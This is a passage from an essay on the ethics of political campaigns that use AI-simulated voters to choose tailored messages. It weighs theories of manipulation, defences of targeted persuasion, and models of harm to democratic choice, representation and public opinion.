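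Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself. When it is wrong, she says, that is because it infringes some other right, so a critic of simulation would have to say which right it infringes. One candidate is a right not to be modelled without consent.

### Two tenants and one leaflet

Suppose the woman and the tenant upstairs receive the same leaflet, which says, truthfully, that rents in the district rose by 9% last year and that the candidate has promised to vote for a cap. A volunteer picked it for the tenant upstairs from a pile of ten, thinking a tenant would want to know. The campaign's software picked it for the woman because it scored highest in thousands of trials on a model of her. Both tenants read it, think about their rent and decide to vote for the candidate.

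If manipulation must bypass or damage reasoning, the campaign manipulated neither the woman nor the tenant upstairs, because both learned a relevant fact and responded sensibly. Neither was manipulated on Noggle's account either, since their beliefs are true and their worry fits the facts. The leaflet could make the woman dwell on rent and forget the schools she cares about more, but it could have the same effect on the tenant upstairs.

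On Noggle's 1996 version, manipulation also depends on whether the influencer was trying to produce a state that they themselves considered faulty. The software doesn't judge any state faulty, and the staff may never have read the winning leaflet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm, which tries many designs and keeps whatever raises some target behaviour, such as voting for a candidate. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, and others hold its designers responsible for not taking enough care. The second answer fits a campaign, because its staff set the target and decided not to check how the winning message worked. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting people to do something and recklessness about how one does it.

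Susser and colleagues' definition treats the two tenants differently. Both assume that somebody thought the leaflet relevant to people who rent, but only the tenant upstairs is right. The woman's case is close to that of the accurate articles about calories, so on this view the campaign has manipulated her. But the definition also requires the influencer to intend the influence to be hidden, and a campaign that just never mentions its software may not meet that condition. The same conduct would also no longer count as manipulation if everyone came to expect campaigns to test messages on models, because the woman's assumptions would then be accurate.

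On Klenk's account too, the campaign has manipulated only the woman, because the software chose the leaflet for its predicted effect, while the volunteer chose it for the reason it gives. It makes no difference that she reasoned well. The case is less clear if staff first discard every draft that is false or irrelevant to her and let the model choose among the rest. The aim of giving her reasons then partly explains the choice, but it is hard to say how much of the choice it must explain for the campaign not to have manipulated her.

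The way the campaign selected the leaflet can matter as evidence. Suppose one draft in ten plays on some weakness of the woman's, and each of these is three times as likely to come top as each of the others. The chance that the winner plays on a weakness is then

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25

The chance is 0.10 for a draft picked without regard to its effect. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone might examine a message more closely after learning that it won thousands of trials. If they find only a true and relevant fact about rents, as in this case, they no longer have that reason for suspicion.

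How a message is selected can also matter because it affects what the campaign would have sent in other circumstances. The volunteer would have held back the leaflet if it had been false or irrelevant, but the software would have sent a frightening rumour if one had been among the drafts and scored higher. The woman is like a patient whose doctor prescribes whichever drug pays the highest commission and happens to prescribe the right one. The patient recovers, but has good reason to object to how the doctor chooses drugs.

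Like the patient's complaint about the doctor, the woman's complaint about the campaign is about conduct. It gives no reason to think that her vote was any less her own than the upstairs tenant's was. This is a problem for the numbered argument, which moves from the campaign's indifference to the claim that it steers her choice. Critics can keep that step if they hold, with Susser and colleagues, that people govern their choices only when they know what is influencing them. Otherwise they would do better to argue that the campaign treats her with disrespect, without appealing to her autonomy.

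Sarah Buss (2005) doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy, since the target still makes the choice. Her best-known example is courtship, much of which is arguably manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen ends, and so less autonomous in one sense. That reply doesn't apply to a campaign that sends voters a true leaflet, because it only covers deception.

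### Whether disclosure would cure the wrong

The campaign could state on the leaflet that it chose the text by testing thousands of versions on a computer model of the reader. If tuning the message is wrong because the influence is hidden, this disclosure should remove the objection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked how much anyone would have to disclose. Cigarette packets carry disturbing pictures, and no one thinks they must also carry an explanation of the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need to know the mechanism, as long as their ordinary assumptions are correct. Smokers understand that health officials want them to stop. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

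By this standard, a one-line label would probably be enough, provided people read it. Someone who accepts the hidden-influence view should then agree that a clearly labelled message is not manipulation, however many trials it has won. A critic may feel that the label leaves out the most useful information, which is which of the woman's traits the text plays on and what the rejected versions said. If she could see that one of them said the council had no power to impose a cap, she would know what to ask the candidate.

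On Klenk's account, a campaign that openly admits it sends whatever works would still be manipulating people, because the admission does not make it any less indifferent.

Jongepier and Wieland expect a clear warning to make this kind of targeting fail. That suggests asking, as a rough test, whether a message would still persuade the voter if she knew how the campaign had chosen it. The rent leaflet might well pass, because rents have still gone up by 9%, but a text that worked by catching her in a panic on the evening after an eviction notice might not. An honest message can also fail the test, since a label may make people distrust a good reason. Only experiments can show how readers respond.

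### Whether the message has to work

Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning it happens only if the attempt affects the target's decision. They compare it with deception, which, unlike lying, requires that the target end up with a false belief. Since effects on voters are hard to establish, they mostly judge "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

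They conclude that Cambridge Analytica's practices were manipulative, no matter how little the firm achieved. They also write that it "seems incontrovertible" that the firm's efforts worked at some level, which goes beyond their evidence. The experiment they cite on psychological targeting measured clicks and conversions, such as purchases, rather than votes.

Evidence of whether tailoring works still matters when judging the practice, because it affects what people can reasonably expect. If tailoring changes very few votes, as it would if predictions about individuals were weak, a reasonable person would not expect it to change any particular recipient's decision. But a campaign that believes its supplier's exaggerated claims may still be trying to manipulate that recipient.

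Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, treats manipulative behaviour and manipulated behaviour as separate subjects. A campaign can therefore behave manipulatively towards a voter who takes no notice. Jongepier and Wieland likewise don't want the judgement of a party to depend on whether its methods had bad consequences. That seems right about blame, since a liar whom nobody believes has still lied. But it doesn't settle how serious the wrong is, and a failed attempt leaves the voter's autonomy unchanged.

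Even if the simulation predicts the woman's responses poorly, she can object that the campaign has shown it doesn't care whether it gives her a good reason. The more serious charge, that the campaign has taken part of the decision away from her, holds only if the simulation predicts her responses well and the message changes what she does.

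## The view that it is ordinary persuasion and can serve voters

Defenders of voter simulation argue that a campaign does not wrong a voter by working out what she will respond to, because everyone who tries to persuade someone does this and only the tools are new. Some expect cheap simulation to make campaigns more relevant to voters and to help candidates who have little money. Others think the hopes and fears are exaggerated, because campaigns change very few votes whatever tools they use. Most of these arguments come from writing about rhetoric or older microtargeting, so some apply to simulated voters better than others.

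### Fitting a speech to its audience

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defined rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case. In several chapters on types of listener, Aristotle describes the young as hopeful, trusting and more concerned with honour than money, and the old as people who have often been cheated and ask what is useful. He says people think well of "speeches adapted to, and reflecting, their own character", so a speaker who knows the types can write to suit them. A council candidate who took this advice might tell students that a rent cap is just and pensioners that it would save them money.

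Aristotle held that rhetoric studies what seems probable to people of a given type, just as medicine studies what will cure a class of patients rather than what will cure Socrates. He thought systematic knowledge of individuals was impossible because they vary endlessly. Simulating an individual voter is an attempt to get such knowledge. But his reason for limiting the theory to types was not a moral one, and practising doctors do treat individual patients.

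Aristotle thought some persuasion improper. He compares moving a judge to anger, envy or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, though he later counts stirring listeners' emotions among the means of persuasion and explains how to do it. In his view, moral purpose rather than skill makes someone a sophist. Defenders of voter simulation can argue that it should also be judged by its purpose, since a campaign could use the software to find either the clearest explanation of a policy or the most frightening rumour about an opponent.

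Some modern theorists defend even the parts of rhetoric that look most dangerous. Garsten argues in *Saving Persuasion* that appeals to emotion and to the commitments of particular communities can draw out citizens' capacity for good judgement. Rob Goodman, a political theorist who used to write speeches in Congress, builds on Garsten in an interview with Clif Mark, *The Glorious History and Ugly Present of Rhetoric feat. Rob Goodman*. He says that speakers who start from what people already believe have to take their values and emotions seriously. On this view, a campaign that starts from the woman's worry about rent shows more regard for her than one that writes a single slogan for everybody.

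The rhetorical tradition has its own standards, so belonging to it doesn't make every use of a practice acceptable. According to *Reason and Rhetoric*, a Law & Liberty review of an Aristotle translation, good rhetoric gives listeners reasons to trust what they hear, and without such reasons it would be mere manipulation or force.

### What voters and small campaigns could gain

A doctor who wants two patients to stop smoking may talk to one about his baby's lungs and to the other about her running times. Teachers change their examples when a pupil doesn't understand, and good canvassers ask what matters to a voter before they mention the candidate. In politics, *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius et al., 2018) lists higher participation and a better match between campaigns and voters' concerns among the promises of microtargeting. A USC Annenberg essay by graduate student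 Michael Kittilson, *If I can't reach you, I'll create a pocket dimension*, applies the idea to synthetic audiences. A climate campaign could talk to a city worker about clean energy and to a retiree on the coast about protecting property values.

Robert Tatterson, who runs a company that sells "Voter Digital Twins", makes the same argument in *Embrace AI* (2026), where he writes that the aim is to speak to the brain clearly rather than to "trick" it. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and he offers no evidence that his replicas resemble the voters they copy.

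Schipper and Woo (2017), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, give the relevance argument a mathematical form. The voters in their model have not thought about every issue and are unsure where the candidates stand. If the candidates can send different messages to different voters, the election turns out as if everyone knew all the issues and all the positions. Competition matters most for issues that voters had not thought about. The candidate who wants a rent cap has little reason to mention it to the woman's neighbour, who owns a home, but the rival may have a very good reason to do so. The result no longer holds if voters cannot reason about politics, for instance by wondering why a candidate has said nothing about rents, or if candidates cannot microtarget. In either case, negative campaigning can restore the result.

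In *Political influence through microtargeting*, Eldar and Hidir present a less encouraging model, which assumes that targeted messages lead voters to learn about their own preferences. Using some parameters estimated from real data, they find that a politician does best by targeting groups that favour the opponent, and they offer this as a rational explanation for negative campaigning. A campaign may therefore most want to reach people to whom it has little to offer. More generally, the campaign's software ranks drafts by how much they move the woman, so relevance serves her only when the message that moves her most is also useful to her.

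The argument about access concerns candidates rather than voters. Alex Baiocco of the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that opposes limits on political speech, argues in *Benefits of "Microtargeting"* (2021) that online targeting gives ordinary people a cheap way to reach others who may share their concerns. Baiocco adds that a ban would favour wealthy groups and the status quo. Simulation could make testing messages cheap as well. A council candidate who cannot afford to pay hundreds of people to compare messages can probably afford to simulate their responses, given how little Das and colleagues spent.

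A rich campaign can buy the same simulation, though, and pay for experiments on real people to correct the simulation's errors. The poorer candidate has to rely on uncorrected predictions, and tailoring messages to weak predictions can work less well than sending everyone the same text. Simulation may still be better than having no way to test messages, but it will narrow the gap between rich and poor campaigns only if the experiments add little accuracy.

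Candidates could also use simulated voters to find out what people want, and then change a policy instead of its wording. Berger, Schneier and colleagues make this case in *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024), an essay for Harvard's Ash Center. The response rate for Pew Research's phone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. A campaign can question simulated respondents at any time and ask any number of follow-up questions. It can also ask about groups too small to poll, such as retirement-age married men in rural Illinois who have no degree and lost a job in the last recession.

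Berger and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Its answers on abortion and the Supreme Court were fairly close to those of real people, but it reversed the two sides on American intervention in Ukraine. Simulated liberals mostly opposed intervention and compared it to the Iraq war, while simulated conservatives supported it. The model's training data ended in September 2021, but the human respondents answered after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

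The team suggests letting simulated respondents read current news and asking real people when the model's predictions are uncertain. That may well correct outdated opinions on national issues. It would help less with problems nobody has written about yet, such as damp in one block of flats, which are what a council candidate would like to discover. Simulated answers are also harder to check for small groups, because there are few real answers to compare them with. A candidate who wants to know what tenants think needs only a synthetic population of tenants, so this benefit doesn't justify building a model of the woman herself.

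### Why the effects may be small

Kreiss (2017) argues in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion* that people are seldom the "unwitting dupes" of political communication. Party loyalty explains much of how they vote, and decades of research have found that campaigns struggle to change their minds. Kreiss, citing Hersh, adds that campaigns lack reliable data on the people they might persuade, such as those with ties to both parties. He therefore thinks microtargeting works best on existing supporters, whom campaigns ask to volunteer, give money and vote. One of his examples is an online advert inviting people to wish Hillary Clinton a happy birthday, which was unlikely to appeal to Republicans.

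Competition may also keep the effects small. If both candidates in the council race simulate the same tenants, each may cancel much of what the other gains.

Kreiss also notes that concern about these techniques is old. In 2006, Phil Howard warned that politicians would use data to decide which citizens received political information, which would lead to what he called "managed citizenship". Alarm has grown since then, but Kreiss considers the evidence of widespread harm thin. Cambridge Analytica, for example, turned out to be much less capable than it had advertised.

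Earlier false alarms are only weak evidence about a new tool. Kreiss was writing before campaigns could use large language models, and part of his case rests on a gap in their data that simulation is supposed to fill. The deflationary position is more useful as a set of predictions that evidence can contradict:

1. A simulation built from the data a campaign normally holds will predict a person's responses little better than their party, age and voting history do.
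2. Choosing a message for each person will add only a fraction of a percentage point to what the best single message achieves, and less in a real campaign than in a survey.
3. Any effect on votes will fade within weeks, or the other side's messages will offset it.
4. Campaigns will gain more from mobilising supporters than from converting opponents.

This view would be much harder to defend if a randomised trial in a contested election found that messages tuned on simulations of individual voters won several percentage points more support than the best single message sent to everyone, and that the gain lasted until polling day. The significance of smaller gains would be debatable, because 50 votes can decide a council seat.

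This position is in tension with the relevance argument. If tailored messages have almost no effect on voters, it is hard to see how they serve voters. Defenders can answer that the woman benefits from learning about the rent cap even if she would have supported the candidate anyway. That is a fair answer, but then voters who receive tailored messages should know more about the candidates.

### When the speaker wants to win

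Patients expect their doctor to put their health first. They can ask questions, and they know roughly what the doctor knows about them because they supplied most of it. A campaign wants the woman's vote whether or not its candidate would be good for her. It is more like a lawyer addressing a jury, since people accept that lawyers try to win. But each lawyer hears the other's speech and can answer it in front of the same jury, while the rival candidate may never learn what the campaign texted to the woman.

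Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, argues that this kind of selection can mislead voters even when a campaign uses only honest, rational arguments. He imagines a politician, Peter, who has good evidence for all his policies but shows each voter only the arguments likely to convince that voter. Mitchell draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that listeners normally expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires. If a driver asks the way to the station and someone names the right road without mentioning that it is one-way, the driver is misled without hearing anything false. Peter's voters likewise assume he would have mentioned any other policy he cared about, so they get a wrong idea of the kind of candidate he is.

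Mitchell considers the objection that Peter has to leave things out to be brief. He answers that an online campaign sends the same people many messages, and Peter could have used some of them for his other arguments.

A better reply from defenders is that few people expect a political advert to give the whole case. Voters who know that adverts are selective will not take Peter's silence about a policy to mean that he doesn't care about it. They can also read his manifesto, and his rival has a reason to tell them what he left out. These replies are fairly convincing for a presidential election with constant news coverage, but less so for a council race in which the campaign's texts may be all that the woman ever hears about the candidate. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a party presents itself as a one-issue party but changes the issue depending on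 whom it is addressing.

Goodman's objection concerns the speaker's risk. He argues in *Just Words* (2021) that political speech is more equitable when both sides are vulnerable. Listeners risk having their convictions changed, and the speaker risks public rejection. In the interview with Mark, he gives the example of Demosthenes, who defended his failed policy of resisting Philip of Macedon by swearing on the Athenians who had died at Marathon. The crowd could have shouted him down, and because he was speaking at a trial, he also faced legal penalties.

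A campaign that tests its appeals on a simulated voter avoids much of that risk, since no real audience hears the bad drafts. Defenders can point out that speakers have always rehearsed, and that a candidate can still lose the election. Goodman would probably reply that rehearsal used to prepare a speaker for a live audience that might object, whereas the woman gets her message alone on a phone. He expects what he calls "algorithmic rhetoric" to be cautious and dull, because politicians say only what they expect, based on their data, that people will accept. If he is right, simulation-tested messages are more likely to bore voters than to control their minds.

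The comparison with a friend is also weaker because the woman can't see the campaign's model of her. When a friend misjudges her, she can say so, and the friend may think again. If the model wrongly treats her as hostile to newcomers, she may receive messages that play on this supposed hostility and never learn why. Defenders can fairly point out that a canvasser may hold the same prejudice, but the woman has a chance to correct it when they talk. A campaign could also give her that chance by letting her see and amend its model of her.

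### Whether the critics are paternalistic

Kreiss suspects that many critics have a low opinion of voters. He sees a "third-person effect" in their worries, in which scholars and journalists assume campaign advertising affects other people more than themselves. They also judge campaigns by an ideal of independent, rational citizens who weigh policies for the general good. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels call a similar picture of democracy a "folk theory" and argue that people vote largely out of loyalty to groups. If so, an advert that appeals to a voter's group identity doesn't corrupt her decision, because she would have decided on that basis anyway.

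Rules to protect the voter from such adverts would then be paternalistic, because they would limit, for her own good, what she can hear. Aristotle similarly thought that citizens in an assembly could guard against irrelevant talk because they were deciding about their own vital interests.

The charge is fair against critics who think ordinary people cannot resist a clever message. It does not apply to critics such as Mitchell, or Susser and colleagues, whose complaint is about what voters have no way of knowing, since even people who reason well can go wrong when they lack relevant information.

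Defenders also disagree about how capable voters are. Schipper and Woo's result requires voters to reason well about politics, while Achen and Bartels, on whom Kreiss relies, think most people know little about it. Mitchell's Peter selects his arguments partly because voters have short attention spans. Inattention may protect voters, since a message they barely read is unlikely to change their minds, though it is also unlikely to inform them.

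According to openresearch.amsterdam, which summarises research by Dobber, the Dutch public has a rather negative view of political microtargeting, and people who worry more about privacy dislike it more. It would be hard to call a rule paternalistic if voters wanted it for their own protection. But people can dislike microtargeting without wanting it banned, and some may worry that other voters, rather than they themselves, are easily swayed.

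## The view that the harm falls on democracy as a whole

Someone can accept that a campaign wronged no particular voter and still object to its effect on the election. When a party gerrymanders, drawing district boundaries to suit itself, it can win most of the seats with a minority of the votes, even if every voter chooses freely and knows all the facts. The fault is in how the votes combine. Some critics of tailored messages similarly argue that even if each message is true and useful to the person who gets it, sending everyone a different one spoils a choice that voters should make together.

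What counts as harm to democracy depends on what democracy is for. On an aggregative view, an election adds up what people want, and it fails when the result does not reflect their interests or preferences. On a deliberative view, citizens should decide after exchanging reasons in public, where others can object. On a representative view, voters choose people to act for them, so those people need to know voters' concerns and answer for their promises. Most democracies try to do all of this. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) distinguish damage to citizens' ability to make informed choices from damage to democratic principles such as equality and accountability. They describe the second kind as more diffuse and longer-lasting. Simulated voters could contribute to both kinds of damage.

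### A platform that everybody votes for

Suppose the council electorate has three equal groups, and a candidate's platform has three measures. Each measure benefits one group by 3 and harms each of the other two by 2.

| | Tenants | Homeowners | Shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rent cap** | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| **Freeze on new building** | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| **Free parking in the centre** | −2 | −2 | +3 |
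| **Whole platform** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The campaign truthfully tells each group only about the measure that helps it. Everybody votes yes, and the platform leaves every group worse off by 1. In separate votes, each measure would have lost by two groups to one. If voters had known the whole platform, nobody would have supported it.

On the aggregative view this is clearly a failure, because a unanimous vote produced a result that is bad for everyone. The deliberative objection is that the groups never had the debate they needed. A tenant who talked to a homeowner about the election might have learned of the building freeze and explained what it would do to rents. But each group thinks it is getting what it wants, so none has much reason to look further.

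Real campaigns have sent messages that conflict in this way. Before Germany's 2021 federal election, the Free Democratic Party (FDP) showed Facebook users with "green" interests an advert promising more climate protection through a state limit on CO2, according to Dark Reading's *Bundestag Bungle*. The party showed frequent travellers an advert that rejected state measures and bans as a response to challenges such as climate change. Facebook kept the targeting information secret, as the privacy group noyb explains, so a late-night television show asked viewers to install a browser extension that recorded it.

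Groups can also use this method against an opponent. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, a Republican-led group called Future Coalition PAC ran adverts in Michigan that stressed Kamala Harris's support for Israel, and adverts in Pennsylvania that contradicted them, according to The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* (2024). 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* (2024) reports that the Michigan adverts went to ZIP codes with many Muslim voters and the Pennsylvania ones to ZIP codes with many Jewish voters. Reporters noticed the contradiction while the adverts were still running. This would have been much harder if each voter had received different wording, because reporters would have had to collect messages from many strangers to compare them.

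Promises that nobody can compare also cause problems after the election. *Online Political Microtargeting* quotes the political scientists Hillygus and Shields, who ask whether politicians can claim a mandate "if citizens are voting on the basis of different policy promises". The council candidate could claim that the whole town voted for the building freeze, although two thirds of the town would have rejected it. The candidate could also drop the rent cap, and only the tenants would know about the broken promise. This is mainly a failure of representation, because voters cannot hold someone to a programme they have never seen. Coalition government makes the problem worse, because a voter who has heard from a party only about health care may not realise that the party cares little about it and will let a coalition partner decide health policy.

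### When a rival or a suspicious voter undoes the result

A rival could ruin the candidate's plan with one leaflet listing all three measures, if voters received it and believed it. The rival would only need to know what is on the platform, not what the campaign texted to each group. That is easy to find out if the candidate has published a manifesto, but not if some promises exist only in private messages.

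Without a rival, tenants could still protect themselves by drawing conclusions from what the campaign leaves out. Suppose a tenant knows that the platform contains two other measures. She thinks each of them will cost her 2 with probability q, and will otherwise make no difference to her. Her expected gain from the platform is then

3 − 2 × 2q = 3 − 4q

She should vote no only if q is above 0.75, which means she has to be fairly sure that the campaign would have told her about the other measures if they had been harmless.

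Economists have studied when voters can reach that degree of certainty. Suppose a voter knows that candidates may stay silent but cannot lie. The candidate whose position suits her best will say so. She then thinks less of any candidate who stays silent, because she knows that candidate doesn't hold the position she likes best. This gives the next-best candidate a reason to speak up too. The process continues until only a candidate with the worst possible position gains nothing by speaking, so the voter can infer that a silent candidate holds that position. Economists usually call this unravelling.

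A voter can learn from a candidate's silence only on issues she already has in mind. If she has never thought about a building freeze, she learns nothing when the candidate doesn't mention it. This is why competition matters most for such issues in Schipper and Woo's model. In the model, a message can name some issues and give vague but true information about the candidate's position on them. Voters then choose the candidate whose positions they expect to be closest to their own, counting only the issues that have come up. If negative campaigning has to make up for voters' poor reasoning, Schipper and Woo find that a single public message may be enough in a presidential election, while parliamentary elections still require attacks that target particular voters.

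*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) reaches a much less reassuring result by letting only one side target its messages. A challenger runs against a status quo that everyone knows. Policies lie on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, with the status quo at 0. The challenger's policy is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and only the challenger knows where it is. The ideal policy is −0.2 for left-wing voters and 0.4 for right-wing voters, and the challenger needs both groups to win. A voter's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from her ideal.

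If everyone gets the same message, the challenger cannot win, because anything that makes left-wing voters prefer the challenger to the status quo makes right-wing voters prefer the status quo. With targeting, the challenger can tell left-wing voters only that the challenger's policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters only that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. A left-wing voter's average loss over her range is 0.04. Her loss under the status quo is 0.2², which is also 0.04, so she is just willing to vote for the challenger. For a right-wing voter, both losses are 0.16. The challenger therefore wins whenever the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2. That range covers 0.6 of a line of length 2, so the chance of winning rises from zero to 30%.

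Voters in this model know which messages the challenger would send in each situation, and they draw the right conclusions. Unravelling stops because a challenger who already wins with a vague message gains nothing from a precise one. Yet almost every victory leaves one group with a policy it likes less than the status quo. Left-wing voters are that group if the policy is to the right of 0, and right-wing voters are if it is to the left. A more divided electorate is easier to exploit. If right-wing voters' ideal policy moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises to about 34%.

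Titova also shows that the result disappears when both candidates can target voters with information about themselves and each other, because all the information is then revealed, as in Schipper and Woo's model. Making all adverts public would also prevent the result, because left-wing and right-wing voters would then have the same information. The result still holds if the incumbent does no more than advertise its own policy to the public.

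The result also disappears if voters care only about who wins. Such voters realise that their vote matters only when the other group also supports the challenger, and they consider what that support implies. A tenant in the three-measures example would wonder why homeowners and shopkeepers were voting for someone who had promised her a rent cap, and would suspect that they had received promises at her expense. But if voters also care even slightly about expressing support for a candidate, Titova's challenger can win again. Titova thinks it is reasonable to assume such motives in large elections, where a single vote almost never decides the outcome.

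*Online Political Microtargeting* and similar warnings treat selective messages as dangerous in themselves, whereas these models make the danger depend on who else can reach the same voters. Another model, in *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy* (2024), compares targeting by interest groups with the fact that people reading news on social media often don't know who produced it. In that model, both make voters worse off, but only ignorance of the source can change who wins. None of the models includes simulated voters. A simulation would help a campaign guess which true message to send each person, and Titova's result suggests that this matters most when the other side has nothing comparable.

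### Voters left out and parties left behind

A campaign that can estimate how each person would respond will also find people who seem not worth contacting. *Online Political Microtargeting* mentions people who are unlikely to vote and people in places where the party expects to win anyway. In Eldar and Hidir's model, the best targets can be a politician's weak supporters and the opponent's strong supporters, so a campaign may skip people whose views fall between these two groups.

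Neglect harms representation because a candidate who never contacts some citizens is less likely to learn what they need. It also harms aggregation if those citizens then don't vote, because the result won't reflect their interests. Voter files record who voted, so citizens who are ignored and don't vote in one election may look even less worth contacting in the next. Simulation could reduce neglect by making it easier to write for small groups, and Summerfield and colleagues note that targeting may increase interest in topics relevant to minority voters. But campaigns would still have to decide that those voters are worth canvassing.

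Unequal access to data and models is often treated as unfair to small parties. In Titova's model it is also unfair to voters, because the better-equipped side can win an election it would lose if voters shared the same information. This conflicts most directly with the aggregative view, since money and data would partly decide an outcome that votes should decide. The political scientist Colin Bennett, quoted in *Online Political Microtargeting*, expects microtargeting to strengthen large, well-financed parties. Suppliers also gain power, since they can refuse clients. Blue State Digital, a campaign firm, said it would never work for a certain Dutch party.

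A language model alone may not give anyone much of an edge, because rivals can use the same one. In *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), the poll analyst Nate Silver says that if he ran a campaign, he would put more money into finding a representative sample of real voters, whose answers his competitors would not have.

### An artificial public opinion

Leaders can also use simulated voters to find out what the public thinks. This worries Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaigns' use of technology since 1996. In an interview in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), she says that political elites help set the topics and stories the public thinks about. If elites ask an AI system what people want and then reflect its answer back to the public, she argues, they create a shared reality that "has at its core artificiality".

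Key describes an episode that shows how this could begin. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that simulates populations. The article did not at first say that the respondents were artificial, so readers had good reason to think it reflected the opinion of their fellow citizens.

Suppose 60% of the public support a policy but a simulation puts support at 40%. Leaders speak and act as if the simulation were right, and each round closes a tenth of the gap between real opinion and the simulated figure. After seven rounds, real support has fallen to about 50%. A poll taken then would make the simulation look much more accurate than it was at the start. The size of the shift is made up, and it would be far smaller if leaders had little influence on opinion. Staff could prevent most of it by checking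 the simulation against real people in every round.

Errors of that size are possible. A politician who relied on the GPT-3.5 respondents that reversed liberal and conservative views on Ukraine would have told each side that it held the other's opinion. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale who also spoke to Karpas, says that language models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers poorly, though outliers can be important in changing other people's minds. Novelli accepts synthetic groups for internal brainstorming, but thinks a party should not rely on one to decide, for example, whether to enter an alliance.

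Stromer-Galley concedes that the older methods also represented the public poorly. Human focus groups left out both the poor and the rich and had too many white and middle-class members, and she says that "we've never had access to true public opinion." She thinks simulations are even further removed, because their data come from a small and rather extreme part of what people post online. Her concession weakens any claim that simulation would corrupt a previously accurate picture of public opinion, though even a badly chosen focus group contains people who can tell the moderator that the question is wrong.

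Governments are interested too. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes public institutions modelling how rural voters might react to climate laws, or how a neighbourhood might react to new zoning rules. Key cites a report that Downing Street's chief of staff had experimented with synthetic voters. But Jon Nash, whose company makes such tools, told Key that policymakers have little interest in them because they lack credibility.

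An accurate simulation would remove the worry about false opinions, but other objections would remain. James He co-founded Artificial Societies, which sells simulated audiences, but he told Key that politicians need to "feel the pain and the joy of the people you're representing". A tenant who goes to a candidate's meeting can bring up the damp in her building, get a promise in front of witnesses and remind the candidate of it a year later. A simulation of her might predict her complaint, but it can't hold anyone to a promise.

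The deliberative version of this view holds that opinions are partly a product of discussion. Saura García (2025), in *Synthetification of public opinion*, lists the breakdown of "communicative action" among the features of a synthetic public opinion. This is the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's term for talking to reach an understanding rather than to get a result. Leaders who consult a simulation learn what people might say before the discussion takes place, and may conclude that it is unnecessary.

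*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how leaders would shape public opinion if AI made it cheap to change. A leader needs majority support for a policy but doesn't know which of two policies will be desirable next year. The cost of shifting opinion rises faster than the size of the shift. If 70% of people support a policy and the leader later wants the opposite one, opinion has to move by 20 points, but if 52% support it, 2 points are enough. If the cost grows with the square of the shift, the smaller shift costs one-hundredth as much. A single leader therefore never gains by building a broader consensus, and sometimes gains by dividing the public more evenly.

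When two opposed leaders alternate in power, the rival can also easily exploit an even split. Each leader then has some reason to push opinion so far to one side that the other cannot afford to bring it back, so cheaper persuasion may either increase or reduce division. Kunievsky assumes that persuasion on this scale works, and measures polarisation by how evenly people split on one question rather than by how much they dislike each other. Still, leaders in the model choose the public's opinions instead of responding to them, which should trouble anyone who thinks democratic leaders should represent the public's views.

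### Whether broadcast campaigns were any better

Defenders of tailoring reply that candidates have always told different groups different things. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) gives examples. Harry Truman sent observers ahead to each stop on his 1948 train tour to find out about local concerns. Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign used private polls to match its economic positions to people with high incomes and its social positions to born-again Christians. Titova adds that John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign gave Black churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights.

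A message broadcast to everyone can also leave out part of the platform. If the council candidate could only broadcast, they would lose by two groups to one if they advertised the rent cap alone. But they would win if they advertised the rent cap and the building freeze without mentioning free parking. Tenants and homeowners would each expect a gain of 3 − 2 = 1, and only the shopkeepers would vote against, expecting a loss of 4. Once the candidate carried out the whole platform, every group would again be worse off by 1.

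So the bad result does not require tailoring, and critics who blame it on microtargeting alone are wrong. But tailoring changes who has a reason to object before the vote. After the broadcast, a third of the electorate opposes the platform and has good reason to read it closely. The shopkeepers would lose from it even with free parking, and they could defeat it by telling the tenants and homeowners what the parking would cost them. With tailored messages, every group has heard how the platform benefits it, so nobody is looking for the drawbacks.

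Broadcast campaigns also risked losing support when a message reached people outside its intended audience. Druckman reviews experiments in which appeals to a particular group did little to persuade its members but put off people outside it. In another study, Spanish-language adverts won support among bilingual voters and lost it among those who spoke only English. This gave candidates a reason not to promise one group something that others would resent. Simulation may reduce that risk, because a campaign can look for wording that persuades members of a group without mentioning the group.

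The same risk discourages outreach that few critics would want to stop. Druckman cites a study in which white Democrats became less supportive of their party after learning of its efforts to reach Latinos. Kennedy might have lost white votes if he had sent his pamphlet to every household. Critics therefore need a reason to object to the council candidate's private promises but not to Kennedy's pamphlet. One possible reason is that each of the candidate's promises disadvantaged the voters who didn't hear about it, while white voters had no legitimate claim to the advantages that civil rights would take from them.

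## The view that modelling a person without consent is itself a wrong

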